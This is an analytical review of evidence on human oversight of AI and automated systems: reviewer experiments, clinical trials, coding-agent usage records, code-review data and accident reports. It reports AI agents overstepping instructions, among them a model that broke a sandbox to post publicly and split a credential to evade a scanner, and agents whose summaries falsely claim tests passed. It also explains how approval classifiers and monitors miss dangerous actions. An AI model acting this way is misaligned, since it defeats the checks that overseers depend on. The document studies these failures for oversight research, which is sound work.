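Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one. Counts calculated from the paper's averages imply that this difference came from two fewer false alarms, and that participants caught no more errors with the new interface. They found errors faster, but the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval for the effect includes zero. They also became more confident when they were wrong. With the new interface, they were on average more confident about the errors they missed than about the ones they caught (4.8 against 4.2). A manager who sought second opinions only on the cases participants doubted would therefore have been more likely to recheck errors they had caught than errors they had missed.

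The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence, because the researchers filled it in from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. The refund clerk would have the same problem with a screen that showed "refund policy followed" only because the agent had reported it. A display that compared the agent's claims with an independent record, such as the original payment, might work better, but this study didn't test one.

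Participants could also search the web freely, and many redid parts of the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Participants probably also caught more errors with both interfaces than they would in everyday life, since several said they wouldn't normally go to that much trouble.

### Physicians given wrong advice

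Expert reviewers should be better at seeing errors, and medicine offers the most direct tests of this. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggestion supposedly from a new AI system but actually written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

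| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The ten correct suggestions acted like a small approval gate. But every radiologist saw them, so we can't tell from this experiment whether less accurate early suggestions would have made the radiologists more careful. Experience mattered much more when the suggestion was wrong, as we would expect if many of the misses occurred because radiologists couldn't recognize the error.

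Radiologists in that study received only a category, whereas a language model can also supply an argument. The same review mentions the concern that fluent, confident language will make people defer more, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

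Physicians given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those given the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the difference there was about 28 points.

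The paper attributes the whole difference to automation bias, which probably overstates the bias's effect. The trial compared wrong advice with good advice and had no group without advice. A physician who would have scored 70% unaided and completely ignored the flawed recommendation would still have scored below one helped by good advice. The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, even among physicians trained to be critical of it, but it can't separate the harm of being misled from the loss of useful help.

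A more recent experiment avoids this problem by having physicians answer first. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions without help. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

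The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. When physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answers 65% of the time.

That average combines two groups with very different results. Physicians who judged that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept the correct answer in only eight of 23. Every physician had to rate the sources before giving a final answer, so failing to look at them can't explain much of the difference.

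The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive-looking sources at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the citations didn't necessarily change her mind. Her judgment that the sources support the answer is a poor safeguard if the answer has influenced how she reads them. A refund clerk who reads the agent's explanation before opening the order record takes the same risk.

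### How common the errors were

Errors were much more common in all of these experiments than they would be for a reviewer at the sampled stage. Testers in Anthropic's study saw one dangerous command per session and caught 14%. A third of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* had silent defects, and participants fixed 39%. Half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong, and participants caught 54%. Signal detection theory predicts that people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, and these results follow that pattern. But the experiments also used different people, tasks and definitions of success, so the pattern is weak evidence. If the theory is right, the higher figures overstate the share of errors that people would catch in late-stage review.

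Frequent errors in an experiment also give a misleading picture of whether the AI does more good than harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of them (2.3%). In 477 readings, a pathologist who had been wrong without assistance was right with it. Even if every wrong prediction had misled a pathologist, there would have been about four times as many corrected readings as misled ones.

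A trial like this measures the AI's overall effect better than one in which half the advice is wrong, but it is a much less efficient way to measure how often people catch the AI's errors. If the AI had been wrong once in 1,000 readings, the whole trial would have contained about five errors. Several pathologists may also have seen the same wrong prediction, which would make the 120 readings less informative than they appear.

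## Usage records from coding agents and code review

Usage records cover months of ordinary work, where dangerous actions occur at their natural rate and mistakes have real consequences. Unlike the experiments, they contain no planted errors, so they can't be used to measure what share of errors people catch.

Nearly all of these records come from programming, which accounts for about half of what agents do through Anthropic's public interface for developers.

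### From approving steps to watching

The largest study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn the prompts off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn in this study lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

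Anthropic argues that these users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. A user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because she can refuse the next prompt, while one who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, interruptions should have fallen.

This is a reasonable argument against the idea that experienced users have stopped watching altogether, but it doesn't show that they watch well. If people interrupted only in sessions where they had switched the prompts off, and all sessions had about the same number of turns, new users would interrupt 25% of the turns in those sessions (5% divided by 20%) and experienced users about 22%. The overall interruption rate would still be nearly twice as high for experienced users, even though they weren't watching more closely.

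Many interruptions also had little to do with catching errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

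The experienced users may not be typical either. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who distrust the agent probably don't use it that much. Some of the rise in auto-approval could therefore come from distrustful users dropping out, and some from people finally changing a default setting they had never liked.

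Human oversight was less common on harder tasks. Among actions that agents took through the developer interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each instruction led to about ten actions on average. Instructions from users whom a model rated as novices at the task led to about five actions, while those from experts led to about 12. The experts' sessions also succeeded more often, so some of their extra delegation may well be justified, though Anthropic judged success from transcripts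 and doesn't know what happened to the work afterward.

The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. But an agent asks only when it detects uncertainty, and the refund agent detected none about the gift card.

### The case against approving everything

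Anthropic concludes from the shift towards monitoring that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because such a rule would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

The experiment in which testers stopped only 14% of dangerous commands supports the first half of this claim. The February study can't settle the matter because it doesn't count the errors people caught under either form of oversight. It also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test code and compare versions before release, but a shop can't test a refund this way.

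Monitoring also fails when an action takes effect before anyone can stop it. By Anthropic's estimate, only 0.8% of the actions on its developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requiring approval only for these would produce one prompt in every 125 actions. The February study gives no reason to reject such a rule, which would cause much less friction than approving everything and might lead people to read the prompts more carefully because they were rare.

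Anthropic sells the agent whose oversight it was studying. Anthropic itself says in *enabling independent research* that analyses published by AI laboratories often answer the laboratory's questions rather than those of outside researchers. Here an outside researcher would probably have asked first how many harmful actions people had let through.

### Ninety-seven per cent of prompts

By August 2026 Anthropic was arguing more directly that manual approval had become a habit. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people approve prompts without giving them the thought they give plans.

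That may be right, but the two rates are closer than they look because a plan covers many actions. If a plan leads to 16 commands and each has an independent 97% chance of approval, the user will approve all 16 about 61% of the time. A plan also gives her more to disagree with, and once she has accepted it, most of the commands that carry it out should be acceptable too.

As with the refund clerk's approval log, a high approval rate could result from a careless reviewer or a good agent. Most rejections are probably of commands that were harmless but not what the user wanted. If all the rejected commands were dangerous, and users caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%, a 3% rejection rate would mean that 22% of all commands were dangerous, which isn't credible.

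The settings people chose are better evidence that they wanted to stop reviewing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets a kind of shell command run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. If those are shares of all users, nearly every user with a rule had a very broad one. The share with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

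This kind of allow-rule is graded autonomy without an approval gate. The user may have seen a dozen harmless Python scripts when she sets the rule, but it covers every Python script the agent writes afterward, including one that deletes a database.

The 97% also excludes every command that users had exempted in advance through allow-rules. The remaining prompts should be less routine on average, but the people who found approval most tiresome are underrepresented among those still answering them.

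### How automated approval works

Anthropic's replacement for these prompts is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version, which handled actions in three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, go ahead, as do actions covered by a user's narrow allow-rules. Auto mode sets the very broad rules aside.
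2. Changes to files inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the model reviews the same material again, with reasoning, before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans those.

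In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage also made the classifier miss more dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

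In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. People make a similar error when they treat approval for one kind of task as approval for another. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August it still recommended human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

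When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The rule resembles Dodge's inspection plan, in which a defect sends the inspector back to checking everything, but it is more lenient. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to accumulate 20 false blocks. A return to manual approval therefore usually means that something is wrong, unless the agent keeps retrying one harmless action that the classifier wrongly blocks. The rule counts only blocked actions, so if the classifier doesn't recognise a kind of danger, the agent can repeat it without triggering a return to manual approval.

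People outside Anthropic have accepted the case for auto mode with reservations. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to approve every few steps won't make them safe, but notes that auto mode's classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. In May and June 2026 it took sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored at least seven out of ten for severity, a level such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic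 found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the monitoring also flags. Suppose manual and auto mode each had 10,000 sessions, including 63 with serious harm, and the monitoring flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate among them would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also raise flags, the rate would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't check whether this explains the difference.

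Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March, and it became available to everyone only on 10 July. Those who used it in May and June were early adopters, who may have been more skilled or given the agent different work. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because auto mode sessions can last longer and so have more time to go wrong.

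The 6.3% figure shows at least that a session under manual approval can end in serious harm that nobody asked for. Some of that harm may have come from commands that an allow-rule let through without a prompt, so the figure may not measure how carefully people read the prompts.

Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that auto mode became the default on 14 August. On 22 October Anthropic announced that, from the following week, it would also be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The published usage figures predate that rollout and cover only Claude Code, so they don't measure how people oversee the agent in the other apps, where they may have no tests to run on its work. The new default also makes future records harder to interpret. Letting the agent run was some evidence of trust in February, when users had to choose it, but it is weaker evidence now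 that they only have to leave the settings alone.

### The same reviewers over seven months

Code review records are closer to retrospective review because a person judges finished work. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which others can comment on, approve or send back before the change becomes part of the project.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Devin, in public projects between January and July 2025. Together they had written 11,429 reviews. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of reviewers' histories to 36.8% in the second half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

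The change looks larger when they divide the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comparing halves is probably safer than comparing tenths. If the tenths are based on the raw number of reviews a person had done, the last tenth contains only the most prolific reviewers, who might have approved more readily from the start.

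Approval could rise because the agents improved and reviewers noticed, so the paper uses several tests to distinguish justified trust from habituation. The first compares how well a reviewer's experience and the date predict approval. In separate regressions for each of 343 reviewers, approval tended to rise with the number of reviews the person had done and hardly at all with the date. That counts against a general improvement in the agents, which should follow the date. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the regressions can't cleanly separate the two effects. Experience might also improve the code, because a reviewer who assigns work to the agent can learn which tasks it handles well and stop giving it the others.

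Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June they approved it about ten percentage points more often, while approval of people's work had fallen to 29.1%, so reviewers evidently hadn't become more lenient about everything. This result is consistent with both explanations, since reviewers may have become habituated to agents' code or learned that it had improved.

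Comparing agents may better show whether the agents or the reviewers changed. If only one agent had improved, approval rates should have risen for that agent alone. Among reviewers who had seen work from at least two agents, they rose by about nine percentage points for Codex, Copilot and Devin alike. This suggests that the reviewers changed, but all of the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues stress that very few people had reviewed enough work from two agents for a direct comparison.

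They rely most on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to cut their comments more, with a correlation of −0.56. They argue that if the trust were justified, people would approve more but inspect as closely as before. However, comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads carefully and finds no defects has little to write. If the code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall, mostly for the same reviewers.

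Reviewers also took longer to respond. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think the requests were waiting in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading, but the records contain no reading times. The changes stayed about the same size, which rules out the explanation that later work was easier because it was shorter.

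Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload best fits the evidence, and they acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality. Without one, justified trust seems to me to fit the evidence about as well.

 Even at the end, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' submissions at each review, so they were hardly waving everything through.

### Twice the output at one company

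*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes some indicators of what happened after review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

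| | Before | April 2026 or end of period |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This looks more like a fixed amount of careful reading spread over more work than a loss of vigilance. If the percentages apply to the same periods as the totals, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

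Reviewers did not review AI-written code more lightly either. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that AI-assisted pull requests across 224 organisations were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review.

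There was no visible sharp drop in quality despite the thinner review at the company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate drifted down by six points, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They add that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality because the review that decides what gets merged had become more lenient or automated.

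Reversals are better evidence, but they also depend on somebody noticing a problem. If people read less of the code, they may find fewer of its defects, and the reversal rate can stay flat while undiscovered defects accumulate. A sudden rise in serious failures would probably have shown up anyway, but slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, might not have. The study did not include the company's incident records. The result is consistent both with people sensibly reviewing less and with a problem that nobody has found yet.

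### What the agent's own report leaves out

Reviewers with too much to read often turn to the summary an agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 sessions from real developers. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

That number makes the summaries look less complete than they are. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical summary made four claims, each of which could count for only one action. A summary that truthfully said "I edited 12 files" would get credit for one edit. A summary should also be shorter than the log, and many of the missing actions must have been routine searches. But a second measure also found little detail. A language model's reconstruction of the types of action from the summary alone scored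 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

Some of the agents' claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another said it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support for 36. They drew these from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the share of all claims with support is probably higher.

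An incomplete summary was also a poor warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the summary was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

Agents often departed from their plans, dropping 28% of the planned steps on average. The further an agent strayed, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than the log, at least in the order and type of actions. Claude Code users who examine plans closely and approve commands quickly could therefore read a sensible plan and a matching summary without learning that the agent had done something else, unless they opened the log.

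## Accident and incident reports

Accident reports can show why an organisation cut back its checking and what harm followed, which usage records rarely do. Investigators start from the harm and work backwards, and they can often interview staff and obtain internal documents.

The quality of the evidence varies a lot between these cases. A federal agency investigated a fatal crash involving an Uber test car and had video of the person supervising the car. Anonymous officers are the main public source on how people reviewed the output of Lavender, an Israeli military system, and the military disputes their account. OpenAI is almost the only source on a model whose access it withdrew and later restored.

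### One operator instead of two

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's data and on video of the operator.

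Uber's formal approval process applied to operators. Trainees spent at least three weeks learning the job, passed written and driving tests, and then had to satisfy a mentor on public roads. When this operator started, in June 2017, every test car carried two people. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop.

That autumn Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB doesn't describe any reliability test that the car had to pass first, so Uber seems to have reduced supervision without an approval gate. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators.

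Uber also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Uber's system detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and it didn't alert the operator during that second. If the hardest braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed down only gently.

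By the night of the crash, the operator had completed the 11-mile route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. If those were all full laps, the fleet had driven about 560,000 miles, too few to rule out a rate of one death every 190,000 miles by the 3/n rule. Nobody had reprimanded the operator, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

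The car's sensors detected Herzberg in time, but Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
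| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and begins the one-second delay | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds in which to react and prevent the crash.

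While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the console, where the NTSB says she had put her phone. According to streaming records, a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. On her first lap that night, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, without incident.

She gave investigators a different account, saying that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, which was part of her job, just before the crash. The tablet recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. The phone was outside the camera's view, so the video shows where she was looking but not what was on the screen.

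The NTSB called the driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Its report cites the 1993 flight simulations, along with Moray and Inagaki, who had objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". Their objection has little force here, because we can tell without calculating optimal monitoring that a driver in a moving car shouldn't look away for 26 seconds.

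It is harder to say whether the car's good record caused her inattention. Drivers of ordinary cars look at their phones too. The NTSB analysed her gaze on a single trip, which can't show whether she looked away more as she gained experience. Working alone may have mattered more than trust in the car, since a colleague in the next seat would have seen the phone. The NTSB says that a second operator would have reminded her of her responsibilities.

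Uber could have found out earlier, because it had cameras filming its operators. It said that managers rarely spot-checked the video at random and usually watched it only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody at Uber had watched this operator's video before the crash.

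If she had looked down as often on earlier trips, a manager who checked five random moments would have had about an 87% chance of seeing her do it at least once. One downward glance wouldn't prove she was using a phone, but it would have been a reason to watch more. Checking a reviewer can be much easier than checking the agent she supervises, because she may be inattentive on every trip while the agent makes a dangerous error on very few.

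Uber stopped testing the day after the crash. When it resumed nine months later, it put two people in each car again and limited testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. In a simulation by Volvo, that system would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests she might have survived even with an inattentive operator.

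### Twenty seconds per target

In *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli military was using an AI system of that name to mark suspected militants in Gaza, with little human oversight. The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published the investigation, which relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

The officers said the military used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand. According to the article's text, as reposted by iSideWith, they found that Lavender had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then authorised its sweeping use.

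A sample of 300 would make that figure fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. But the figure also depends on how the staff decided who was affiliated with Hamas, and affiliation is a looser category than membership of its military wing.

The error rate might also have changed after the check. Taylor Woodcock, a researcher in international law, says in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that Lavender gave everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that everyone above a chosen threshold became a target. If so, lowering the threshold would have added people with weaker signs of membership, and more than one in ten of them would probably have been misidentified.

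In Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, officers said that before the war several people would discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off. Once the army had approved the AI system Lavender's lists, they said, nobody required them to examine why it had selected someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. They normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male, according to the investigation as quoted by Longreads (2024). In TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*, one officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

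On this account, the military stayed at the prior review stage. A person still approved each target before a strike, but the approval came to involve much less work. The statement "a human approves every target" would have been true before and after the change.

The officers said the military knew that Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten and sometimes marked people only loosely connected to militant groups. Checking a target's sex can find only some of those errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 selections were wrong, and 30 of those 100 were women. The check would remove the 30 and leave 70 wrong selections among 970, or about 7%.

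If their account is accurate, these officers knew that errors were common, unlike the refund clerk, who expected none. They approved selections anyway, while superiors shouted at them for more targets. Training them to be more vigilant would have done little without more time and permission to use it. One officer also said that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier." Some of Skitka's students similarly felt they could off-load responsibility to their aid.

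The Israeli military rejects the central claims. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information on members of armed groups up to date, and says the database is not a list of people the military may attack.

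The statement also says that the military's directives require analysts to examine targets independently before a strike and verify that they meet the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions. For each target, the military must assess the expected military advantage and harm to civilians, and it says it does not strike when that harm would be excessive. It denies having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

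*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises a further explanation that the military gave in June 2024. The military said that its data tools do not generate strike orders, and that analysts must independently investigate suggestions from Habsora, another of its systems, and obtain an authorised officer's approval.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. For example, staff may have carried out a required examination in 20 seconds. But the officers say Lavender selected suspected militants, and the military says it has no AI system that does so. The statement in the Guardian gives no figure for how long reviews took and doesn't mention the sample.

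Outsiders can't settle the disagreement. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, argues that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems. No one has independently audited the one-in-ten error rate. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, though it cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible. Even if the six officers described their own work accurately, they may not be representative of everyone who reviewed targets. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target and which files they opened would resolve much of the dispute about human review.

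### Access withdrawn and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company took autonomy away from an agent and later gave some of it back. OpenAI had designed the agent's model to work alone for very long periods, and allowed limited internal use under monitoring. Existing evaluations had not revealed the behaviour that later caused trouble.

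In one task, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point.

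OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Reviewing the agent's work afterwards could not make the information private again.

In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. OpenAI uses this example to argue that individual steps can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. That is a good reason to distrust software that judges each action separately. The workaround would have been easier for a person reading the log to spot, because the model said openly, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner.

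OpenAI then paused internal access. It built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

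Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity, but it gives no counts. In one missed case, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, it tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. The harm was low partly because neither action succeeded.

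This approval gate was built from known failures. It was a sensible first test, but passing it provides little evidence that the safeguards will stop new kinds of failure.

When OpenAI published its account, access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention in that time. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions there were, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The monitor may also miss the circumventions it was built to detect.

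The new arrangement still depends on how users respond to alerts. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often, which could make people take the remaining alerts more seriously. OpenAI reports no figures on how often users let a paused session continue, or how often that was the right decision.

The GitHub submission is public, but outsiders can't check most of the rest. OpenAI also had an interest in presenting the episode as a success for gradual release, which it recommends. OpenAI later wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that another incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment. Those agents may not have been working under the long-running model's safeguards, so the break-in doesn't establish that those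 safeguards failed.

### Accidents without a denominator

The Tempe investigation shows how a company changed a human reviewer's job over time, whereas in a laboratory experiment the experimenter sets that job. Uber had practical reasons for switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking and for removing the second operator, but both decisions left more to the remaining operator. Managers seldom checked whether she was watching the road. The NTSB found that Uber's testing division had no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risk.

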